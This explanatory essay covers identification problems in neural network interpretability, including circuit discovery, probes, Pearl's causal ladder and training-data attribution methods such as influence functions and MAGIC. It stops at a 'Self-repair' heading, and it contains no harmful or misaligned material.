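# What explanation and attribution methods for neural networks can establish: identification assumptions and overclaiming

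## What does it mean for an explanation to be identified?

Explanation methods for neural networks take a trained network and return an account of why it produces a given output or behaviour. A neural network is a long chain of simple numerical operations, and an automated training process determines their settings, called weights. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but nobody writes down the resulting computation, which in a large language model involves billions of numbers. Explanation methods are meant to reduce that computation to something a person can use, such as a list of the input words that mattered or a small part of the network that produces the behaviour. Identification, a term from statistics, concerns whether such an account is the right one or one of many that would have looked just as good.

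*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods now in use. Feature attribution gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a score for its contribution to one output. Examples include saliency maps, which display the scores as highlights on the image or text, and two methods called SHAP and LIME. Training-data attribution scores the training examples instead, typically by estimating how the network would change if an example had counted for more or less in training.

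Other methods work with the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input and measures how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero. Repeating such tests can yield a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to produce a behaviour. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model trained to rewrite the activations as combinations of learned features, using only a few at a time, in the hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept. Some researchers instead start with a candidate algorithm and search the activations for values that match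 its steps.

These methods rarely fail to produce an explanation, so getting one is weak evidence that it is correct. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that the standard analysis of the time picked out spots in its brain that seemed to predict emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after that study, collects reports in which feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. To judge an explanation, one also has to know what else the same evidence would have supported.

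### Estimands and equivalence classes

An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, fixed before choosing how to measure it. An estimator is the procedure that approximates it from data. Suppose the question is whether a certain layer of a language model affects how often the model refuses harmful requests. One possible estimand is the average change in the probability of refusal, over all prompts of a stated kind, when the layer's activations are replaced with a fixed value. An estimator would be to make that replacement on 500 prompts and average the resulting changes. A probe on the same layer has a different estimand, which is how well a classifier can predict refusal from the activations. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues that interpretability research should adopt the language of causal inference, observes that most papers never state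 a causal estimand.

An equivalence class is the set of explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the idea with two iron filings, one magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. The class therefore depends on which tests someone has run.

Identification is the property that the evidence, under stated assumptions, fixes a single value of the estimand. The formal version starts from a statistical model, a family of probability distributions $P_\theta$ over possible observations, one for each value of the unknown $\theta$. The model is identifiable if different values always imply different distributions:

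$$\theta \neq \theta' \;\Longrightarrow\; P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}$$

Suppose an instrument reports the sum of two unknown numbers, $a + b$, with some random noise. The pairs (1, 4) and (2, 3) produce the same distribution of readings, so no number of readings can distinguish them. The sum is therefore identified, but the pair is not. A researcher who wants to know $a$ must either measure something else or assume something that can't be checked from the readings, such as $b = 0$. This is an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for the evidence to single out the claimed answer.

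Knowing only the equivalence class can be enough for some tasks. Joshi and colleagues propose that sorting inputs into two groups requires knowing the network's internal features only up to a linear transformation, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires knowing each feature separately. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the scheme of parameters and readings to explanations. The circuit, probe or algorithm takes the place of $\theta$, and the recorded activations and outputs, with or without interventions, take the place of the readings.

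### What is left to identify when the weights are known

It is not obvious what could be left unidentified when an investigator has a neural network's weights. Identification problems usually arise because an investigator cannot observe or change something relevant. An epidemiologist, for example, cannot assign people to smoke for forty years, and unmeasured differences between smokers and non-smokers may account for the illnesses she records. Someone with a network's weights can read every activation on any input, set any activation to any value, and run the network again.

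The effect of an intervention on a neural network is identified. A network together with a distribution of inputs forms a structural causal model, a set of variables in which a known function computes each one from its causes. An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(V = v)$, replaces one of those functions with a constant. The question "What outputs result if this activation takes the value $v$?" therefore has exactly one answer, and running the network gives it, up to the error from trying a limited number of inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that effects are identified in causal mediation analysis, the family of methods that measure how much of an effect on the output passes through a given component. The further claim that the mechanism is located in that component is not identified.

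A network's weights describe it completely, but nobody would accept them as an explanation. People want a simplification, and measurements may not identify a single one, because many different simplifications can agree with the same network on everything a researcher has measured. Full access to the weights also does not settle what "mechanism" or "concept" refers to, so concluding "this is the mechanism" from a measured effect requires premises that the measurement does not supply. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a preprint that argues for stating such premises openly, list three for activation patching: the tested components account for all the causal pathways, patching does not activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the behavioural score reflects the property of interest.

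Even with full access to a network, many different explanations can fit it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to list every circuit in it. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that gave the correct output every time. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found about 536 different interpretations per circuit on average, after discounting trivial relabellings such as swapping 0 and 1. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms, and found 159 perfect placements of those algorithms in the network, with at least one for each.

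This is a toy example, and Méloux and colleagues allow that large language models might behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. The small size does help test whether full access to a network is enough to make an explanation unique. There were no hidden variables, the weights were known, and the search covered every circuit, yet the explanation was still not unique.

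### Two pathways, one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through an even smaller case by hand. The input $X$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input. The output $Y$ is $A$ OR $B$, so $Y$ always equals $X$, and either route from input to output would be enough by itself.

Suppose a researcher wants to find the circuit. The candidates are the empty circuit, $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$. The usual test sets every node outside the candidate to 0 and compares the output with that of the full network. All three nonempty candidates get a perfect score. Keeping only $A$ sets $B$ to 0, so $Y = A = X$, which is correct. Keeping only $B$ works the same way, and keeping both changes nothing. The empty circuit always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever $X = 1$, so its error is $p$.

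Preferring the smallest circuit rules out $\{A, B\}$ but leaves $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$, which have one node each. No other simplicity criterion can favor one over the other, because swapping the labels $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged, and any criterion that ignores labels must rank the two circuits equally.

Neither circuit always matches the full network when the researcher sets nodes by hand. If the researcher forces $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the full network outputs 1, because one of the inputs to OR is now 1. The circuit $\{B\}$ wrongly outputs 0, because it doesn't include $A$. The circuit $\{A\}$ fails in the same way when the researcher forces $B$ to 1.

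| | $X = 1$, nothing forced | $X = 0$, $A$ forced to 1 | $X = 0$, $B$ forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\{A, B\}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\{A\}$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\{B\}$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only $\{A, B\}$ matches the network in every column. This is also the candidate that the preference for small circuits threw away.

If we ablate one node at a time in the full network, setting either $A$ or $B$ to 0, the other node still carries the signal and $Y$ still equals $X$. A researcher who ranks nodes by the damage their removal does will give both a score of zero and conclude that neither matters. Yet the same two experiments are informative when compared with what each circuit implies. If $\{A\}$ were the whole circuit, setting $A$ to 0 would have fixed the output at 0, and it did not. Researchers have seen components compensate for an ablated one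 in real language models, and they call this the hydra effect.

One could fairly object that $\{A, B\}$ is the better explanation only because of a state the network never reaches by itself. $A$ and $B$ always agree on natural inputs, so $A = 1$, $B = 0$ occurs only if someone forces it. I do not think studying the network can settle whether an explanation has to cover such states, because that depends on what the researcher wants it for. Knowing in advance which nodes to force also helped the researcher. In a large network, a backup route may switch on only in some contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that finding the interventions that would expose it is an open problem.

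### Tasks, and four ways to fail

The network in the example never changed. The answer became unique because the tests did. For this reason *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats identification as a property of a task carried out on a system, and specifies a task by three things:

1. a distribution $\mu$ over queries, the questions about the network that the explanation should answer;
2. a set $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations, such as all circuits or all linear probes;
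3. an error measure $D$, which scores how far an explanation's answer is from the network's.

Write $\mathfrak{C}$ for the network with its input distribution, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ for the true answer to a query $q$, and $S_e(q)$ for the answer that explanation $e$ gives. The risk of $e$ is its average error over the queries:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[ D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big) \right]$$

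The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest risk, up to symmetries that the researcher declared acceptable beforehand. In the two-pathway example, $\mathcal{E}$ is the same four circuits throughout. When $\mu$ includes only the natural inputs, three circuits tie at zero risk. When $\mu$ also includes the forced settings, $\{B\}$ has a risk of at least $(1 - p)$ times the weight that $\mu$ puts on forcing $A$ to 1. The same bound holds for $\{A\}$ with $A$ and $B$ swapped, and $\{A, B\}$ stays at zero.

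Researchers already make these three choices when they use existing methods, mostly without stating them. In a probe study, the admissible explanations are linear classifiers, the queries are passive observations, and the measure is classification error. In a circuit study, the admissible explanations are subgraphs, the queries are ablations of everything outside each subgraph, and the measure is how far the output distribution moves, with the result usually called faithfulness. If some admissible explanation answers every query exactly, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. Shortening the list of admissible explanations can shrink the set too, but if that leaves only one, it is unique because of what the researcher assumed belongs on the list. Researchers can still pick a task that a favourite explanation is bound to win, but they have to make that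 choice visible.

The remedy depends on the source of the ambiguity. Probes, attributions and sparse autoencoders are mostly ambiguous because of underspecification, in which many models fit the same data. The main remedy is to narrow the set of admissible explanations. In ablation and circuit studies, the source is more often overdetermination, in which the network contains several pathways that are each sufficient, like $A$ and $B$, and the main remedy is a richer set of queries.

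*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation can fail, and the two-node network can illustrate all of them. Estimation error, one of the four, comes from having too little data or mishandling it. If a researcher samples only inputs with $X = 0$, even the empty circuit looks perfect, and sampling more inputs will correct this. The salmon result is also an estimation error, because the researchers tested many spots in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

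Misspecification means that no admissible explanation fits well. If the researcher admits only one-node circuits and includes both forced settings among the queries, every candidate fails on at least one query, and only a wider set of candidates will help. Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well, as in the three-way tie, and more inputs of the same kind won't break the tie.

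The fourth failure is making a claim that doesn't match the quantity measured. Node $A$ predicts $Y$ perfectly, but it is false to claim that the network needs $A$ to produce $Y$, since removing $A$ leaves $Y$ unchanged.

The position paper presents non-identifiability as the common cause of the field's problems. That claim seems somewhat too strong given the paper's own evidence. In its opening demonstration, correlations and a probe appear to find sentiment in a language model with random weights. Under the paper's own classification, this is a case of estimation error and mismatch.

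### Pearl's ladder

Many mismatches between quantity and claim follow a pattern that the computer scientist Judea Pearl described for causal questions. He places these questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on the rung above. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a language model that refuses some requests and complies with others.

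On the rung of association, a researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refuses, and checks whether the activations $h$ at some layer predict the refusal $y$ (whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$). If they do, the researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. The prediction would be just as accurate if an earlier layer encoded something else that influenced both the activations and the refusal.

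To support a claim about intervention, the researcher overwrites the activations with a chosen value $\tilde{h}$, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and compares $p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde{h}))$ with the normal refusal rate. A difference shows that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

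A counterfactual question is about one particular run. For example, if a jailbreak prompt $x_0$ produced activations $h_0$ and a harmful answer $y_0$, we can ask what change to $h_0$ would have made the model refuse $x_0$. A good answer supports a claim only about that run. Extending the claim to other prompts also requires a model of how the relevant variables depend on each other.

Pearl's method for computing counterfactuals has three steps. Abduction infers the background conditions behind the observed run, action changes a variable, and prediction computes the result under the same background conditions. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary activation patching performs only the action step, so most counterfactual claims in this field are actually claims about interventions.

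This looks too strict for claims about raw activations. If a network runs on a known input with no random sampling, there are no background conditions to infer, and rerunning it with one activation changed shows exactly what the output would have been. The difficulty returns for claims about a concept, such as the model's recognition that a request is harmful, because nobody has the equations that govern how that concept would have responded. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching gives the same result as a true counterfactual in transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

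Evidence on the right rung is still not enough to identify an answer. Joshi and colleagues use the term "rung mismatch" for errors such as reading refusal off a layer and concluding that the layer computes it. They use "identification gap" for a different mistake, such as forcing $A$ to 1 in the two-node network, seeing $Y$ change, and concluding that $A$ is the mechanism. Both the evidence and the claim are interventional in this case, but forcing $B$ would have had the same effect.

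### When a unique answer is needed

Some researchers doubt that uniqueness is worth pursuing. Realists think a trained network implements one particular algorithm and want to know which, so they need evidence that singles it out. Pragmatists ask only that an explanation help people predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues consider this a legitimate way to accept many valid explanations, as long as researchers say what the explanation is for. One pragmatic approach is to judge methods by their success on well-chosen proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success is informative beyond the proxy only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also solve the proxy but fail at the real goal, and that this requirement is itself a demand for identification.

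The two-node network suggests that both sides are partly right. The explanation $\{A\}$ is enough to predict $Y$ without error on ordinary inputs. But disabling $A$ leaves $Y$ unchanged, so someone who relies on that explanation to switch the behaviour off will fail.

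## What does it mean to attribute an output to training examples?

Most explanation methods take a trained network as given. Training-data attribution relates the network's output to the examples it learned from. Its usual estimand is counterfactual. It is how much the output would change if one removed an example from the training set and retrained the network.

Write $D$ for the training set, $z$ for one example in it, and $\theta(D)$ for the weights that training on $D$ produces. Let $m$ be any measurement of the trained network, such as its loss on a test question (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse). The leave-one-out effect of $z$ is

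$$\Delta(z) = m\big(\theta(D \setminus \{z\})\big) - m\big(\theta(D)\big)$$

The effect of removing a group of examples, called the group-removal effect, need not equal the sum of the effects of removing each example alone. If the training set contains two copies of a document, removing either copy alone may not change the output even though removing both does, much like the two pathways $A$ and $B$.

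### One training run or the average over many

The formula treats training as a function that returns one network for each dataset. In practice, training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Training twice on the same data with different seeds gives two different networks.

Suppose a network is trained with one of two equally likely random seeds. With a certain document in the training set, its loss on a question is 2 under seed 1 and 4 under seed 2. Without the document, the losses are reversed. Removing the document raises the loss by 2 under seed 1 and lowers it by 2 under seed 2, so the average effect is zero. The distribution of losses is also the same with and without the document. A researcher who trained thousands of networks on each dataset, picking a seed at random each time, would find no difference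 in the losses beyond sampling noise, even though the document affected every network trained on it.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, a preprint, call the effect on one fixed run "single-model" attribution and separate it from the average. If $f$ is the output after retraining with a random seed and $\hat f$ is a method's prediction, the expected squared error splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

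A better method can shrink only the first term. Fixing the seed makes the second term zero, but researchers still have to choose how to remove an example from the training sequence. They can leave its place in the batch empty, or shift later examples forward, which changes every batch after it. Ilyas and Engstrom give the removed example a weight of zero, which leaves the rest of the sequence in place.

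The average effect is hard to measure because training is noisy. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) found that variation from initialisation and batching often overshadows the influence of a single example. They found few pairs of training and test examples with a consistent effect across runs, and they recommend trusting attributions only for those pairs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) draw the milder conclusion that the leave-one-out effect is a good target but takes many runs to detect.

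If removing a training example shifts the average output by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, reducing the standard error of the estimated shift to half its size takes about 800 independent runs with the example and 800 without. Using the same random seeds in both sets can reduce the number of runs needed. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a validation experiment of this kind with GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and only 1,024 training sequences. Testing the removal of each of 50 examples with the same 50 seeds took 2,550 training runs, which would be impractical for a large language model.

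### The influence function

Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ and $J(\theta)$ the average loss over all $N$ training examples. Instead of deleting $z$ outright, reduce its weight by a small amount $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises $J(\theta) - \varepsilon L(z, \theta)$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the original problem and $\varepsilon = 1/N$ removes $z$. At the minimum, $\theta_\varepsilon$, the gradient is zero:

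$$\nabla J(\theta_\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H \,\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = \nabla L(z, \theta^*), \qquad H = \nabla^2 J(\theta^*)$$

where $\theta^*$ is the original minimum and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves there. Solving for the derivative, taking a step of $1/N$ and multiplying by the gradient of the test loss gives the estimate:

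$$\Delta(z) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

A positive value means that removing $z$ would raise the test loss, so $z$ was helping.

The approximation works well on easy problems. For example, when a model with one parameter is fitted by squared error to ten numbers whose average is 5, the best value for the parameter is that average. If one of the numbers is 14, the influence function predicts that removing it will move the parameter to 4.1, and it actually moves to 4.

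Each step of the derivation relied on an assumption:

- Training reached a minimum, and retraining would end at the minimum that grows continuously out of it. A strongly convex loss, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, guarantees that there is only one to reach.
- The Hessian has an inverse.
- The change in the weights is small enough for a first derivative to describe it.

Neural networks violate all of these assumptions to some degree. Their loss has many minima, it is flat in some directions (so the Hessian has no inverse), and engineers often stop training before it converges. Researchers usually add a constant $\lambda$, called damping, to the diagonal of the Hessian to make it invertible. They also approximate the inverse, because calculating it exactly takes far too much computation for a modern network.

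### What the estimate measures in a neural network

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with actual retraining, mainly using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. One network, trained on a small dataset of flower measurements called Iris, was tiny enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

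The correlations were lower in larger networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 in a network of 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in the much deeper ResNet-50. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, it was below 0.15 for both test images tried.

Basu and colleagues acknowledge that their retraining results were a poor standard of comparison. They continued training from the trained weights for a short time instead of retraining from scratch. When they did this for the ImageNet network with nothing removed, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

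*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) traces the disagreement between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining to five sources. Two are approximation errors, one from using a first derivative and the other from approximating the inverse Hessian. The other three arise because the two methods measure different quantities. The influence function describes a change starting from the trained weights, whereas leave-one-out retraining starts from scratch. Damping keeps the weights near their trained values. If the network had not converged, further training would change it even if no example were removed. These three differences accounted for most of the disagreement in every neural network tested.

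They then wrote down the question that influence functions do answer, and called its solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With $\theta^s$ for the trained weights and $f(\theta, x_i)$ for the prediction on training input $x_i$, it is

$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i),\, f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \;-\; \varepsilon L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

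The first term penalises changes in the network's predictions on the training data, measured by the Bregman divergence. The second rewards doing worse on $z$, and the third penalises moving the weights. So the PBRF describes how the trained network would change if we made it do worse on $z$ while changing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible.

For a small fully connected network on MNIST, influence estimates had a Pearson correlation of −0.55 with the results of retraining from scratch and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.81. Rank correlations with the PBRF varied more, from 0.52 to 0.99 across five networks.

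This justifies the estimator by changing the estimand. The new estimand also depends on $\lambda$, which researchers often choose to keep the calculation stable, so two studies with different damping estimate slightly different quantities. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is still useful for finding mislabelled examples, which seems right because finding them does not depend on what retraining would do. But the PBRF does not support the claim that a model would have answered differently if it had never seen a document. The same limit applies to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which scaled the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters and adopts the PBRF as its target.

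### The linear datamodeling score

Since testing single removals is so expensive, researchers usually validate attribution methods on large groups. The standard test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which goes as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, such as half of it.
2. Train on each subset, preferably with several seeds, and average the output on a chosen query.
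3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured outputs across the subsets.
5. Average this correlation over many queries.

A high score shows that sums of attributions rank random subsets of the training data well. Such sums can also model average outputs very well. *Datamodels* (2022) reports a near-perfect match on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, between linear predictions and outputs averaged over 100 networks trained on each subset.

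But a method can have a high LDS and still be wrong about individual examples. Suppose a training set contains two copies of a document, the model gives a certain answer if it has seen at least one, and a method scores each copy 1 and everything else 0. A random half of the data contains neither copy about a quarter of the time, one copy half the time and both a quarter of the time. For these three cases, the method predicts totals of 0, 1 and 2, and the measured outputs are 0, 1 and 1. The Spearman correlation is about 0.82, yet removing either copy alone would change nothing, so both scores are wrong as leave-one-out effects. A method that correctly gave each copy a leave-one-out effect of zero would predict the same total for every subset, so its predictions would not correlate with the outputs.

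*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that different functions from training subsets to outputs can have the same attribution scores, and a test that uses only the scores cannot distinguish them. Those functions form an equivalence class in the sense used earlier. Removing fewer examples at a time reduces this problem because it stays closer to the case of one missing example.

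A low LDS is ambiguous too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, a preprint, work out how much noise between runs drags the score down. If $\rho$ is the correlation with the true average output, $R$ the number of seeds per subset, and $\kappa$ the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets, then the version of the score that uses Pearson correlation comes out as

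$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \kappa / R}}$$

Vary and colleagues estimate a median $\kappa$ of 3.43 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, so a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five. For BERT, an older language model, on a question-answering dataset, $\kappa$ is 0.19 and a perfect method would score 0.98 with five seeds. Raw scores on the two datasets are therefore not comparable. They estimate the noise from as few as two seeds and correct for it, which can reproduce the usual five-seed score with between a half and a fifth as many training runs.

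### Exact answers for one run, and whole distributions

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, attributes the output of a single training run. It fixes the seed and computes the exact derivative of the output with respect to each example's weight, working backwards through every step of training. It requires neither convexity nor an inverse Hessian. They tested it by removing small subsets of the data, retraining with the same seed each time, and computing the LDS. When they removed a random 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance.

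Some of that gap probably comes from the choice of estimand, since the competing methods estimate the average over runs. Even so, 0.97 is strong evidence that the effect of small random removals on one run is predictable. The evidence is weaker for any particular document, because each test removed many examples at once. MAGIC's accuracy also falls as the removals approach 20%, where a first derivative no longer describes the change well.

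Each MAGIC query takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. MAGIC also requires a smooth training procedure, meaning that small changes in the data weights cause only small changes in the derivative. Many standard procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then MAGIC cannot account for data seen in those steps.

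Mlodozeniec and colleagues study how removing a training example changes the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. In a small regression task, the example whose removal changed the distribution most shifted the average only modestly when removed, but made the outputs much more variable. Removing a different example shifted the average most, so a method that reports average effects would rank the first example too low.

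They also prove a result that gives influence functions a new justification. As training continues, the derivative of the network's final weights with respect to the weight on one training example, followed through an actual training run, approaches the influence function plus a component along directions in which the loss is flat. The proof does not require a convex loss, but it does require that step sizes shrink on a suitable schedule, that training settles quickly enough into a local minimum, and that the removed example's gradient has no component along the flat directions there. In a regression experiment, the two quantities reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. However, that experiment compares one approximation with another, and the theorem is of little use for a network whose training stopped early.

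### Did this document cause that output?

Suppose a writer claims that a language model produced a passage because its developer trained it on her book. Each estimand would support a different statement:

| What someone estimates | What they can claim |
|---|---|
| Effect on one fixed run | Repeating this training run without the book would have changed this model's output |
| Average effect over runs | Training on the book changes the output on average |
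| Change in distribution | Training on the book changes how often such outputs occur, or how much they vary |
| Group removal | Any of the above, for the book together with a stated list of copies and related texts |
| PBRF | Making the finished model slightly worse on the book would change the output |
| Similarity | The output resembles the book |

The developer might train a new model without the book and show that it still produces the passage. The passage could still have come from the book, because other copies or works derived from it may remain in the data, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) explains. The effect of removing the whole group is a better estimand here, but someone has to decide which derivative works belong in the group, and no attribution method can do that. If the new model does not produce the passage, the writer has a better argument, but training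 is random, and changing the seed alone might have stopped the model from producing it. She would need results from the original seed or from many runs.

A court might also want a stricter test than whether removing a work changes the output. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes that an output depends on a work if the model could not produce that output without the work in its training data. A book could make a passage ten times as likely and still fail this test, because the model could have produced the passage without it.

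Similarity between an output and a training example is easy to measure, but also easy to mistake for proof that the example influenced the output. For music models, *Computational Copyright* (2023) compared three automatic measures of similarity with the effects of retraining on subsets of the data and found correlations close to zero for all three. *DataDignity* (2026), which ranks candidate source documents for a model's answer, warns against treating a high rank as proof that the document caused the answer. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025) is more optimistic about attribution as forensic evidence, and gives the example of a rightsholder's hidden watermark appearing in a generated image. That would be good evidence that the developer trained on the marked work, but it wouldn't show whether the model would have produced a similar image without that work. Testing this for one fixed run requires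 the initial weights, the data order and the training code, which usually only the developer has.

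## Does a circuit that reproduces a behaviour show how the network produces it?

To find a circuit, researchers search a trained network for the parts that produce a behaviour. They usually test a candidate by ablating everything else and checking whether the behaviour remains. Passing this test does not show how the full network produces the behaviour, because other parts may also contribute and the network may work differently when most of its parts are disabled.

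### Finding the circuit for indirect objects

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. The paper measured performance on sentences generated from 15 templates, using the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The average difference was 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

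GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. Each layer also has an MLP, a block that processes every position separately. Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that matter by working backwards from the output:

1. They ran the model on a sentence, but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its value from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They call this path patching, because the replaced value travels only along chosen paths. For three late heads, the logit difference fell sharply.
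2. They examined what those heads do. The heads attend mostly to Mary and copy whichever name they attend to, so the paper calls them Name Mover Heads.
3. They patched the heads that feed into the Name Movers, and found four that steer them away from John.
4. They repeated this for the inputs of those four, and found heads that detect that John appears twice.

The result reads as a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the other.

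To check for missing parts, Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, along with two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the names they attend to. The final circuit has 26 heads and does not describe the MLPs, which stayed on throughout. However, the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled.

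### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Setting a head's output to zero is a crude way to ablate it, because later parts of the network may depend on its usual value. Wang and colleagues instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences from the same template with three different names. This keeps information about the grammar but removes information about which name appears twice.

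Write $M$ for the full model, $C$ for the circuit, and $F(C)$ for the average logit difference with every head outside $C$ ablated. The paper sets three tests:

- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
- Completeness: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. This catches a missing parallel pathway. In the two-pathway network described earlier, removing $A$ destroys the circuit $\{A\}$ but leaves the full network's output unchanged.
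- Minimality: for every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some $K$ such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ makes a large difference to $F$.

The circuit kept 87% of the model's performance, a faithfulness gap of 0.46. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1%. The circuit failed the completeness test. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small incompleteness scores, but a search for the worst subset found a score of 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference.

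A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. It would rank above the larger circuit on faithfulness alone, even though the omitted heads have been shown to affect the output.

If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating Mary as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23%, while adding another mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. This is better evidence for the algorithm, because it supports the idea that GPT-2 small detects repetition. It is not evidence for these particular 26 heads, since any set of heads that detects repetition would lead to the same prediction.

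### From an ablation effect to a mechanism

The faithfulness experiment identifies a definite quantity: the average logit difference on sentences from these templates when every head outside the circuit takes its three-name average. Anyone who repeats the experiment will get the same answer, up to sampling error. Claiming that GPT-2 small uses this circuit to find indirect objects requires further assumptions:

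- The circuit leaves out no parallel pathway.
- The ablation does not switch on a pathway that is normally inactive. (Patching only part of an activation can cause the same problem.)
- The replacement value removes the relevant information and disturbs nothing else.
- Parts that stay on in every test, such as the MLPs here, do not do the work credited to the circuit.
- The metric captures the behaviour. A circuit that only has to score Mary above John may manage it in some other way.
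- The prompts represent one behaviour, and do not mix several that rely on different circuits.
- No rival circuit fits equally well.

Researchers can test most of these, but rarely exhaustively. The completeness test alone would require checking about 67 million subsets for a circuit of 26 heads.

### Self-repair

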